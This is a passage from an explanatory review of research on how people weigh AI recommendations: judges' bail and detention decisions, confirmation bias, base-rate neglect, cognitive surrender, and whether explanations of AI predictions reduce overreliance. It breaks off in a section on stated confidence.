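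In this version of the model, people follow both kinds of advice too much. The thresholds move by different amounts in percentage points (up 15 and down about 11), but the odds at which the doctor acts change by a factor of two in both cases, from 1:3 to 2:3 or 1:6. Researchers could still observe more wrong decisions after one kind of advice if more patients fall between its threshold and the correct one.

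The damage can be small when the advice is good. In an example from the paper, a person and an algorithm each see a different random number between 0 and 1, and there is a problem if the numbers add up to at least 1. The algorithm recommends acting if its number is above 1/2. When both kinds of error are equally bad, a person without advice is wrong 25% of the time. Someone who uses the advice correctly is wrong 12.5% of the time, and someone with a λ of 2 is wrong 13.9% of the time, so they still get about eight-ninths of the benefit.

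Reluctance to contradict the algorithm does more harm when its advice contains little information. If the advice were a coin toss, and the person knew this but still disliked contradicting it, they would be wrong 27.8% of the time and would do better with no advice.

### Who gets the blame?

McLaughlin and Spiess think the extra penalty can be external as well as psychological. A doctor who harms a patient after departing from a recommended procedure may face a malpractice suit, and a judge who releases a defendant against advice may have to explain the decision if the defendant commits a crime.

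These penalties are often one-sided. If a judge detains someone who would have behaved well, nobody finds out, because the person never had the chance to show it. Similarly, a manager who hires a poor worker against an algorithm's advice has to explain a visible failure, while one who turns down a good applicant usually doesn't. If λ = 2 applies only to missed cases, and a missed case costs three times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is still 1/7 after advice to detain but stays at the correct 1/4 after advice to release.

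One-sided blame could also explain the investment results. An expert who recommends a project against the AI's advice looks foolish if it fails, but few people will notice if an expert ignores advice to invest and misses a success. Experts would then give extra weight to a "no" and normal weight to a "yes", much as Basu and colleagues found. The asymmetry did not appear with human advice, but that counts against this explanation only if experts would be blamed just as much for ignoring a human's warning.

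The two accounts differ more clearly in other situations:

| | People doubt the AI's tacit knowledge | Errors against the advice hurt more |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to accept | People investigate for themselves and often disagree | People follow it too much, or normally if blame is one-sided |
| Advice that adds no information | No effect | People still follow it |
| More public scrutiny of errors | No obvious effect | People follow the advice more |

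"Yes" advice can backfire by prompting extra scrutiny. Suppose an expert would have approved a project after a quick look, but the AI's advice to invest prompts a careful examination and the expert rejects the project. The advice has moved the expert away from the recommended choice. This cannot happen in the model of recommendation-dependent preferences if the advice is at all informative. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) uses a more general framework but also assumes that recommendations can only move people towards the recommended action. If AI advice often triggers extra scrutiny, that assumption will sometimes be wrong.

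### Bail judges in Kentucky

Recommendations usually arrive together with new information, which makes it hard to tell which of the two people respond to. A policy change in Kentucky separated them fairly well. After an arrest, a judge decides on what conditions the defendant can leave jail before trial. Before the change, Kentucky judges could already see an algorithm's prediction of whether the defendant would miss court or be arrested again. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* explains that the algorithm scored each defendant from 0 to 24 points, with 0–5 counting as low risk, 6–13 as moderate and 14–24 as high.

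In June 2011, the state began recommending that judges not require money bail from defendants with low or moderate risk. It did not change how it calculated the scores. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared these defendants, before and after the change, with high-risk defendants, who received no new recommendation. Decisions not to require money bail rose by about 50% for the low-risk and moderate-risk group, and by about 40% for defendants just below the high-risk cutoff.

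Part of the increase might have come from the predictions, because the new policy also required judges to consider them. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the risk levels in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the remaining cases, Albright found that the recommendation itself still increased lenient decisions by 30–40% near the cutoff. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with minor offenses who had no risk factors, even though judges should need little help from an algorithm to see that these people are low risk.

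Doubts about the algorithm's information can't explain this, since the recommendation added almost nothing to what the judges already knew. Albright suggests that the recommendation reduced the judges' liability. If a judge follows the recommendation and the defendant commits a crime, its designer takes some of the blame.

Here, following advice makes an error less bad, which differs slightly from McLaughlin and Spiess's account, in which going against advice makes an error worse. But the two accounts can produce the same decisions, so data on judges' decisions alone can't distinguish them. Suppose a wrongful release costs the judge three times as much as a wrongful detention, and a recommendation to release halves the cost of a wrongful release. The threshold for detention becomes 1/(1 + 1.5) = 2/5, the same as when λ = 2 doubled the cost of a false alarm.

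The results count against the one-sided version, in which judges are punished only for ignoring advice to detain. Under that version, adding recommendations to release would have changed nothing. However, judges may have followed the recommendations because they saw them as state policy, regardless of what they expected to be blamed for. Because Kentucky introduced only lenient recommendations, the study can't show whether judges would have responded more strongly to harsh ones.

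A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that, under reforms in Kentucky and Virginia, risk assessment tools recommended less incarceration for many defendants but had little effect on judges' incarceration decisions. Judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the tools. These findings don't necessarily contradict Albright, who measured whether judges required money bail, because a defendant who would pay bail immediately goes home whether or not the judge requires it.

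### Detention and release

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, studied a tool that advised US immigration officers to detain someone, release them or refer the case to a supervisor. Officers overrode well over half of its recommendations to release someone but almost none of its recommendations to detain.

This looks like the one-sided pattern, but override rates can be misleading. An officer who detained 95% of people regardless of what the tool recommended would override 95% of release recommendations and 5% of detention recommendations. The asymmetry would reflect the officer's preference for detention, not a different response to the two kinds of advice.

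A change in the tool's advice provides a better test. In June 2017, the immigration agency stopped the tool from recommending release, and the tool began recommending detention in more than 90% of cases. The share of people released fell from about 10% to about 5%. Officers became only slightly more likely to override advice to detain, and supervisors reversed more of the officers' decisions to release. The earlier release recommendations had therefore probably influenced officers, even though officers rejected most of them. The effect of the advice is harder to isolate than in Kentucky because the agency also changed the tool's risk predictions at the same time and made the tool refer far fewer cases to supervisors.

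Officers' lack of independence from their supervisors may also have mattered. Hausman knows of no other setting in which officials almost never overrode advice to detain. Judges in two studies leaned in opposite directions. In one that Hausman cites, they overrode 12% of recommendations to release and more than half of those to detain. In the other, by Stevenson and Doleac, they overrode 57% of recommendations to divert offenders from incarceration and 27% of recommendations against diversion. These figures have the same weakness as the immigration officers' override rates, so they mainly show that people don't reject the same kind of advice more often in every setting.

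Elections offer a more direct test of whether blame matters. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking reelection were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before a competitive election, and that their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. The judges' knowledge of the algorithm is unlikely to have changed so quickly, but releasing someone who then commits a crime does more political damage before an election. In the example with a threshold of 1/7, raising λ from 2 to 4 lowers the threshold to 1/13. But a judge who became harsher before elections would also follow more advice to detain, even without a special fear of contradicting the algorithm.

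The extra detentions made little difference to how often defendants missed court or committed new offenses. In the model, following advice too closely makes decisions worse because people stop using information the algorithm lacks. The harm is small if that information has little value. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang) found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. These judges would have lost little by deferring more, though a small minority used their discretion well.

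Judges' responses also depend on the defendant. McLaughlin and Spiess cite Stevenson and Doleac's finding that judges were less willing to accept harsh recommendations for young defendants and lenient ones for older defendants, probably because courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. A judge may therefore resist a harsh recommendation in one case and a lenient one in the next, and averaging over all defendants could hide both reactions.

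## What other shortcuts do people take with AI advice?

People may accept an AI's advice, whether yes or no, more easily when it agrees with what they already think. They may also forget how rare a disease is, avoid corrections that take work, or use the AI's answer simply because it is available. Each shortcut can lead people to follow wrong advice but can also be reasonable.

### Accepting advice that agrees

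Confirmation bias is people's tendency to look for information that fits what they already believe and to give it more weight than information that contradicts it. With AI advice, the main danger is that the person and the AI make the same mistake. Someone who wrongly thinks their symptoms are harmless may not see a doctor if a symptom checker gives the same answer.

*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) tested how 81 people respond when an AI appears to agree or disagree with them. Each participant read eight short descriptions of patients, chose one of three diagnoses for each, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a supposed AI recommend a diagnosis and give a brief reason. The researchers had scripted it to agree with the participant in four cases and disagree in the other four. Participants then chose a diagnosis and rated their confidence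 again.

| | AI agreed | AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Participants changed their diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Average confidence before advice | 4.46 | 4.42 |
| Average confidence after advice | 5.42 | 4.34 |
| Average time for the final decision | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

The researchers accept that automation bias alone could explain the first row, since someone who always defers to the AI changes their answer only when it disagrees. Their main evidence for confirmation bias is that confidence rose by almost a full point after agreement but barely fell after disagreement. They argue that an unbiased person would respond about equally to both.

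However, participants who follow Bayes' rule can show the same pattern, because their second rating is for whichever diagnosis they finally chose. Suppose a participant gives their first diagnosis a 60% chance of being right and each alternative 20%. The AI is right 70% of the time and picks each wrong diagnosis 15% of the time.

- If the AI agrees, the chance that the first diagnosis is right rises to (0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.15) = 87.5%.
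- If the AI disagrees, the chance that its suggestion is right is (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.15) = 54%, and the first diagnosis falls to 35%.

The participant should therefore switch after disagreement. Even without any bias, their confidence in their final answer rises from 60% to 87.5% in one case and falls only to 54% in the other.

Participants who kept their diagnosis after disagreement provide a better test. Their confidence fell by only 0.36 points, while agreement raised confidence by 0.96. In the example, a participant who starts at 80% should keep their diagnosis either way, but their confidence should rise to 95% after agreement and fall to 59% after disagreement. These participants therefore seem to have reacted too little to disagreement, as confirmation bias predicts. But they may have kept their diagnosis because the AI's reason for disagreeing was unconvincing,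 which would also justify a small drop in confidence. The researchers did not score any diagnosis as correct, so the experiment can't show whether participants were right to keep theirs.

Conflicting advice can also make people less confident even when they reject it. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment by Soleimanof and Neufeld with 440 people. After a short conversation, participants decided how much money to give another person and predicted how much that person had given them. They then saw a supposed AI estimate, which the researchers had set above or below their prediction.

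Participants were less confident after seeing the advice, especially if they rejected it. In the self-diagnosis experiment, participants who kept their diagnosis also lost confidence, while those who switched gained a little (0.24 points). So people who reject conflicting advice don't necessarily ignore it. However, Soleimanof and Neufeld had no group without advice, so participants could have lost some of that confidence from thinking about the question again.

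The same experiment suggests that some people can tell when to take the AI's advice. Among participants whose confidence was a good guide to their accuracy, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. The difference was smaller among participants whose confidence was a poor guide.

### When is agreement a good sign?

Agreement is useful evidence if the AI reached its answer independently. It can also help people judge how reliable the AI is when they never learn the right answers. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) proposes that people use their own confidence to make this judgment.

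Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions and is right 95% of the time when they feel sure. If their errors are independent of the adviser's, an adviser that is right 90% of the time will agree with them on 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86% of the questions they feel sure about. An adviser that is right only 60% of the time will agree on 59%, so the person can recognize the better adviser by how often it agrees with them. When the person is only guessing, each adviser will agree with them half the time, so they can't use agreement to tell which is better.

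This method fails if the person is often sure and wrong, because they will favor advisers who share their mistakes. It also fails if the AI has seen the person's answer and tends to repeat it. Even when the AI is reliable, a person who neglects correlation will become too confident when it agrees with them.

### Ignoring how rare something is

Base-rate neglect means giving too little weight to how common something is. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* illustrates it with breast cancer screening. Suppose that 1% of the women screened have cancer, and an AI flags 80% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. Among 1,000 women:

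| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| No cancer | 99 | 891 | 990 |

Only 8 of the 107 flagged women, about 7.5%, have cancer. People often confuse this figure with the 80% of cancers that the test detects, and even doctors make this mistake.

An AI can also neglect the base rate if a disease is much more common in its training data than among the people it will assess. If half the women in the training data had cancer, the same evidence would imply an 89% chance of cancer, which would be too high for a clinic where 1% of women have cancer.

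The experiment in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* combined the two problems. Its 46 participants decided whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, based on symptoms that all three can cause. The researchers told them that colds are extremely common, influenza is common and dengue is very rare in Europe. Participants assessed 60 patients with each of two AIs, giving a diagnosis before and after seeing its advice. One AI was trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease. The other was trained on cases that were about 90% dengue, a problem known as class imbalance. Both gave correct advice for exactly half the patients.

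Before receiving advice, participants chose dengue roughly 63 times for every 100 times they chose a cold, and chose influenza about as often as a cold. The researchers conclude that participants took account of dengue's rarity but neglected the difference in how common influenza and colds are.

Advice from the balanced AI moved participants towards colds, while advice from the unbalanced AI moved them towards dengue. As they worked with the unbalanced AI, they also began to choose dengue more often before seeing its advice, so they seem to have learned its bias. Yet they rarely switched to its advice when it was correct and their first answer was wrong. Their average score for reliance on correct advice was 0.12, compared with 0.55 for the balanced AI.

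Whether participants neglected base rates depends on which group of patients the rates are taken from. Among ordinary European patients with these symptoms, 63 diagnoses of dengue for every 100 colds would be far too many. But the cases shown with the balanced AI were spread evenly over the three diseases, so a participant who never chose dengue because it is rare would have misdiagnosed every dengue patient in the experiment. The results are therefore better evidence that people can learn an AI's bias than that they were biased to begin with.

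### Avoiding the work of a correction

People may also accept an AI's mistake because correcting it takes effort. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 online workers who checked greenhouse gas numbers from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a number that an AI had supposedly taken from it, such as a company's emissions in 2020. Workers had to say whether the number was correct. Half of the workers had to enter the correct value whenever they said a number was wrong, while the other half could just move on.

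Workers who had to enter a value marked fewer figures as wrong and accepted more of the AI's errors. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, so they were right slightly more often overall (68% against 66%). This advantage disappeared in an analysis that accounted for differences between the workers.

Whether this reluctance does harm depends on how often the AI is wrong. Four of the seven figures that counted towards accuracy were wrong. Suppose reluctance makes workers miss an extra 5% of wrong figures but stops them from rejecting 10% of correct ones. At the study's error rate, 400 of every 700 figures would be wrong, so reluctance would add 20 mistakes and prevent 30. If 600 were wrong, it would add 30 and prevent 10.

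Laziness is one possible explanation, but workers might also accept a figure they suspect is wrong because they can't find the right one. Workers caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for reporting emissions. Some workers who had to search for the right value may also have found that the AI's figure was correct.

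Beck and colleagues also offered half the workers a bonus of £0.75 if they finished among the most accurate 10%, but this had no clear effect. It also didn't matter whether the AI's first three figures were all right or all wrong. Workers' attitudes to AI mattered more. Sceptical workers caught more errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct figures.

### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

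Entering a correction is easier than working out an answer from scratch. People who don't have an answer can say so, but if an AI has suggested one, they can write that down instead.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some could also consult an AI, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose questions that it almost always got wrong.

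In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI but only 6% when it was available. In the second, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the other three, some participants earned $0.10 for each correct answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining:

| | No AI, no pay | AI, no pay | No AI, pay | AI, pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined: third experiment | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
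| Declined: fourth experiment | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Declined: fifth experiment | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |
| Correct: third experiment | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Correct: fourth experiment | 28% | 11% | 27% | 16% |
| Correct: fifth experiment | 27% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The effect also occurred in the fifth experiment, where the AI's answer appeared automatically, so it does not depend on people asking for the answer. In the third experiment, unpaid participants rated their confidence at 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it.

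When the AI was available, paid participants consulted it less often and got more answers right, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI, and lost more money as a result. In the fourth experiment, participants without AI gave 27 correct and 32 wrong answers per 100 questions and lost $0.50, while those with AI gave 16 correct and 76 wrong answers and lost $6.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the AI was unreliable, but whether it was sensible depends on what participants had reason to believe. These payments made answering worthwhile whenever the chance of being right was above 50%. Someone who had usually received good answers from chatbots could reasonably have expected a higher chance than that, and nothing in the experiment told them these questions were exceptions. On this view, participants misjudged the AI's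 accuracy but were right to answer given what they believed.

The experiments used questions chosen to make the AI fail, so they measure how susceptible people are to wrong answers, not how much harm AI normally does. Stronger models often answered most of the same questions correctly. Participants who stopped saying "I don't know" might have become more accurate with one of those models.

Some people must have accepted the AI's wrong answers not only when they would otherwise have said "I don't know", but also when they would have answered correctly alone. Across the three experiments in the table, unpaid participants answered 27.5% of questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it.

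### Following a chatbot's right and wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used a chatbot that was right about half the time, so they could measure both the benefit of good answers and the harm of bad ones. Participants worked on seven problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

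In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short reason. Participants consulted it on slightly more than half the problems. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

The 80% overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answers anyway. Participants working alone got 45.8% of the problems right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. These figures include problems on which they did not consult it. If the chatbot affected only people who consulted it, a wrong answer lowered their accuracy by about 27 percentage points (14.3 / 0.528).

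Shaw and Nave call uncritically adopting an AI's answers "cognitive surrender", but note that it is not always irrational. In this experiment, it helped on average. If the chatbot were right half the time, participants with access to it would get about 51% of the problems right, more than those working alone. If they used it at the same rates, it would help as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised participants' average confidence from 65% to 77%, more than the improvement in accuracy justified.

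In a second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants only 30 seconds per problem. These participants solved fewer problems, but there was no reliable evidence that time pressure made them worse at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones.

In a third experiment, all 450 participants could use the chatbot on every problem except one. Some earned $0.20 and a ticket to a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each problem whether they had been right.

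| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the chatbot when it was right | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected its answer when it was wrong | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Correct without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Pay and feedback more than doubled the share of wrong chatbot answers that participants rejected. But they also made participants much better at solving problems alone, and people who know the answer can more easily spot a wrong one. Compared with working alone, seeing a wrong chatbot answer still lowered accuracy by 18.7 percentage points with pay and feedback, and by 11.7 without them. The difference between these drops is imprecise because each participant solved only one problem without the chatbot, but there is no sign that the harm shrank.

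Shaw and Nave gave participants both pay and feedback, so we can't tell from their experiment which helped. Pay alone made Marcoccia's participants somewhat more accurate when they had AI, while Beck's bonus had no clear effect. The difference could be because only the top 10% of Beck's workers received the bonus, whereas Marcoccia's participants gained or lost money on every answer.

These experiments seem to conflict with the finding that people give advice too little weight. University of Milan-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* reports that people underuse advice most when it comes from the best advisers. People may accept that an adviser usually knows more than they do, but think this case is an exception.

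One possible explanation is that people defend an answer they have already given, as in the standard two-step experiment, but readily accept the AI's answer when they have none of their own. The film questions and reasoning problems did not require a first answer, and many participants probably had no idea what color the uniform was. But the tasks also differed in other ways, so comparing these experiments can't show that giving a first answer made the difference.

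## Do explanations that show the reasons behind a prediction correct these biases?

People often misuse an AI's advice because they can't see how the AI reached it. A planner who adds 50 ice creams to a forecast because of hot weather may not know that the forecast already accounts for the weather. An obvious remedy is to show the AI's reasons, and computer scientists have developed many methods for doing this. They expected that people would reject bad advice if they saw the bad reasons behind it.

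In experiments, explanations have corrected these biases less often than hoped. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 27 articles on tasks in which people choose between fixed options. People with explained AI advice did better than people with no AI, but only slightly better than people who saw the same kind of advice without an explanation. Studies with a higher risk of bias, meaning weaknesses in design or reporting that could distort the results, tended to find larger gains. The type of explanation made no significant difference. The small effect is an average, so explanations could still help in some tasks and do harm in others.

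### Trust and discrimination

An explanation can correct errors in how people use advice only if it improves discrimination, their ability to tell right advice from wrong. It has to raise their acceptance of right advice more than their acceptance of wrong advice, but many explanations could raise both equally.

Suppose people make 100 yes-or-no decisions with an AI. The table compares two invented explanations with no explanation:

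| | No explanation | Explanation that only raises trust | Explanation that improves discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 70% | 85% | 80% |
| Wrong advice followed | 50% | 65% | 30% |
| Difference | 20 points | 20 points | 50 points |
| Correct decisions if the AI is right 80 times | 66 | 75 | 78 |
| Correct decisions if the AI is right 40 times | 58 | 55 | 74 |

When the AI is right 80 times, the two explanations look almost equally good. But people who see the trust-raising one simply follow 15 percentage points more of everything, and a label reading "this system is usually right" might have done the same. The change in accuracy depends on how often the AI is right:

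change in accuracy = (share of advice that is right × rise in following right advice) − (share that is wrong × rise in following wrong advice)

If an explanation raises people's acceptance of both correct and incorrect recommendations by 15 percentage points, their accuracy improves when the AI is right more than half the time and falls when it is right less often. So when the AI is usually right, an experiment that reports only overall accuracy can't show whether people understood the explanation or just trusted the AI more.

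More trust can still help when people trust a good AI too little. The students who rejected good advice to lower their rental price are an example, although asking for an explanation had little effect on them. But more trust doesn't help people decide which recommendations to reject.

### Explanations as a sign of competence

Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested explanations on tasks that included judging the sentiment of a text and answering questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, so they had no obvious reason to defer to it. According to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), explanations made participants more likely to follow both right and wrong predictions, and did not improve accuracy over predictions alone. Even explanations written by humans had this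 effect.

One interpretation is that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, without judging what the explanation contains. Similarly, a patient may trust a doctor more for explaining a diagnosis in detail, even if the patient can't follow the details.

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), looked for this effect using explanations that weighted each factor. They asked 200 online participants whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. They answered, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their own. About half also saw how much each feature of the car had counted for or against the AI's answer. The AI was originally 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its input data until it was right only half the time.

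After the task, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI was and how responsible it was for the outcome. Those who found it more transparent also tended to think it more competent and more responsible, and participants who held either of these beliefs more strongly gave up right answers for the AI's wrong ones more often. Among participants with similar beliefs about competence and responsibility, those who found the AI more transparent made this mistake less often. Overall, perceived transparency was related almost equally to switching to right answers (0.174) and switching to wrong ones (0.173). This pattern resembles the one in the table for an explanation that only raises trust.

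But Matschak and colleagues randomized only whether participants saw explanations, not how transparent the AI seemed to them. Participants rated the AI at the end, so those who had often deferred to it may have called it clear and competent to justify doing so. The differences between the randomized groups were much smaller. The reported correlations imply that participants who saw explanations switched to a wrong answer on about 0.3 more of the 12 cars, on average, than those who didn't, and to a right answer on about 0.1 more. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

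On average, participants gave up a right answer about once and corrected a wrong one 0.6 times. The researchers suggest that people find it harder to admit a mistake than to be talked out of a right answer. But if participants were right about 62% of the time on their own, they had more right answers to give up than wrong ones to correct, so they would show this pattern even if they were equally willing to switch in both situations.

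### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people decide, perhaps unconsciously, whether an explanation is worth checking. Suppose a right answer is worth $1 to someone and the AI is right 80% of the time. Following the AI without checking loses 20 cents on average, so a thorough check is worthwhile only if the effort seems to cost less than that:

cost of checking < value of a right answer × chance that the AI is wrong

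An explanation prevents errors only if it makes the AI's answer easy enough to check that people who would otherwise have accepted it will check it. People check answers to easy tasks even without an explanation, and they won't check an explanation that is as hard to follow as the task itself.

To test the idea, the researchers asked participants which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its proposed path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall. Five experiments with 731 people varied the costs and benefits of checking:

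| What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|
| Size of the maze, with or without a highlighted path | The path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 × 50), but made no clear difference in smaller ones |
| Path highlighted on the maze or written out ("left, up, right") | Overreliance was lower with the highlighted path, while the written one was no better than no explanation |
| How obvious the AI's mistakes were | When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody followed a wrong suggestion |
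| Pay for each correct maze: $0.01 or $0.50 | Overreliance was lower with higher pay |
| Pay that participants would give up to have an explanation | They gave up more in harder mazes, and more for a highlighted path than for a written one |

In the largest mazes, the highlighted path also made participants more accurate overall, so they were not just rejecting more suggestions regardless of whether they were right. The blue path result is less certain than it looks, because only 15 people saw that path and each saw only about three wrong suggestions.

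The effect of pay fits the rule well. With an AI that is wrong 20% of the time, checking a maze earns a participant an average of 0.2 cents more when a right answer pays 1 cent, and 10 cents more when it pays 50. A participant who skips the check when a right answer pays 1 cent may be choosing sensibly by their own goals. In a hospital, however, a clinician who skips the check saves effort while the patient suffers from any mistake.

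Vasconcelos and colleagues think their account also explains Bansal's results. Judging sentiment may have been so easy that people didn't need help, while the explanations for the admission test may have been too hard to follow. This would explain why explanations failed to reduce overreliance, but not why they increased it. We would expect an increase if people read explanations as a sign of the AI's competence.

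In the mazes, the written paths were hard to use but did not increase overreliance, which counts against the competence account. But the researchers had tried to keep trust out of the experiment, for instance by calling the AI's answers "suggestions". Both accounts may be right, but in different settings.

The mazes were also unusually favorable to explanations, because a path that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right. Weighted factors don't provide such proof, since an owner who sees that a rental website added $25 for a balcony can't check that figure without already knowing what balconies are worth. The researchers warn that common explanations give only a rough idea of how a model works and may not show whether a prediction is right.

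### Learning the AI's weights

Some people do study the explanation, but this can create biases of its own. In *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2021), 607 people played an investment game. In each round, participants could keep 10 units of money or lend them to a borrower. They doubled their money if the borrower repaid and lost it otherwise. Participants saw ten characteristics of each borrower, such as patience, competitiveness and gender, and then an AI's prediction of whether the borrower would repay, which was right about 70% of the time. About half also saw colored bars that showed how strongly each characteristic counted for or against repayment.

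Participants who saw the bars were about 5 percentage points less likely to follow a prediction that the borrower would repay. They gave more weight to competitiveness, patience and gender, which had long bars, and less to agreeableness, which had fairly little weight in the AI's predictions. So they adopted part of the AI's reasoning rather than simply taking the explanation as a reason to trust it.

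Showing people the AI's weights is useful if those weights are right and their own are wrong. An explanation can also help some people notice that an AI discriminates, but it can lead others to discriminate. In this study, the AI counted being male as evidence against repayment, and participants who saw this became less willing to lend to men.

Explanations can also encourage double counting. The prediction already accounts for competitiveness, so an investor who follows it and then marks the borrower down for being competitive counts the same evidence twice. Participants gave the prediction less weight, which may have offset some of the double counting.

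People don't adopt all the displayed weights equally. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023), the published version of the paper, reports that participants showed confirmation bias when they changed their beliefs, so misconceptions could persist and even accumulate. It adds a second study, in which 153 property experts estimated listing prices for German apartments.

For example, an owner might believe that balconies matter a lot and distance to the station hardly at all. The website's explanation adds $25 for the balcony and subtracts $15 for the distance. If the owner becomes more confident about balconies but dismisses the station figure, the explanation has reinforced what they already believed, even though part of it contradicted them. Some doubt about surprising figures is reasonable, since they may be a sign that the AI is wrong. But an owner who never changes their mind about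 the station, however many flats they see and however accurate the website proves to be, is not learning from the evidence.

### Contrasting cases

Showing people a contrasting case, such as the higher income that would have got an applicant a loan, might help them more than showing weighted factors because it makes them imagine a different answer. *When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025) cites a clinical study by Lee and Chew in which contrasting cases reduced overreliance by 21% compared with weighted factors.

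In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 participants practiced on eight loan applications and then accepted or rejected eight more. One group had no AI, and another saw an AI's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy. The other four groups saw the same information plus one type of explanation each: similar past cases, weighted factors, an if-then rule or contrasting cases.

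Cau and Spano expected weighted factors to work best. The estimated gains in accuracy would raise someone who is right half the time without AI to about 58% with weighted factors and 60% with contrasting cases. Neither gain was significant (p = 0.035 and p = 0.015) at the strict threshold of 0.01 that the researchers set because they tested several hypotheses. Both gains were measured against the group without AI, so even a significant gain would not have shown that the explanation added anything to the AI's prediction. The researchers found no differences in accuracy among the groups with AI.

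A more encouraging follow-up analysis separated cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong. It found a clear benefit of contrasting cases (p = 0.0015) that almost disappeared when the AI was right. This suggests that contrasting cases helped people discriminate better, rejecting wrong advice without also rejecting right advice. Cau and Spano are more cautious and say that contrasting cases may sometimes confuse people when the AI is right. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and it rests on only three wrong recommendations, so it needs to be repeated.

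Participants found contrasting cases harder to understand than weighted factors, even though contrasting cases had a slightly larger estimated benefit. A company that chose the explanation its users found clearest could therefore choose the less effective one.

In Kuhl and Bush's study of gender bias, 294 participants acted as hiring managers and chose between two candidates 60 times, first 20 times alone, then 20 with an AI, then 20 alone again. For half the participants, the AI recommended the man whenever a man and a woman competed. For the other half, it recommended the woman. Some participants also saw explanations that used contrasting cases, such as "If candidate B's Education had been higher, I would have recommended candidate B."

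These explanations were misleading because the AI had chosen by gender, and the software had picked a qualification on which the rejected candidate scored lower. Participants followed the AI about 70% of the time when the candidates were similarly qualified, and the explanations made no significant difference (p = 0.123). Only eight participants noticed a bias.

The explanations did seem to affect people's later decisions. When participants chose alone between equally qualified candidates, those who had seen no explanations had moved towards the gender the AI favored, while those who had seen explanations had moved towards the other gender. Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations provoked resistance to the AI's preferences.

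If so, the explanations replaced one bias with another, because an unbiased person would have no preference between equally qualified men and women, whichever gender the AI had favored. The contrast between the groups is statistically strong (p = 0.003), but it comes from the 130 participants who happened to see equally qualified pairs both before and after using the AI. It is also hard to explain, because so few people noticed what they were supposedly resisting.

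### Stated confidence

If an AI is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, and 60% of the time when it reports 60%, people can tell which recommendations are more likely to be right without understanding its reasons. They only need to rely on it less when its confidence is low. But they may treat high confidence as proof that a recommendation is right.

Cau and Spano found that participants were much more likely to follow predictions with high stated confidence, and found these decisions easier. Their figures for each application show how this affected right and wrong advice (the averages are calculated from those figures):

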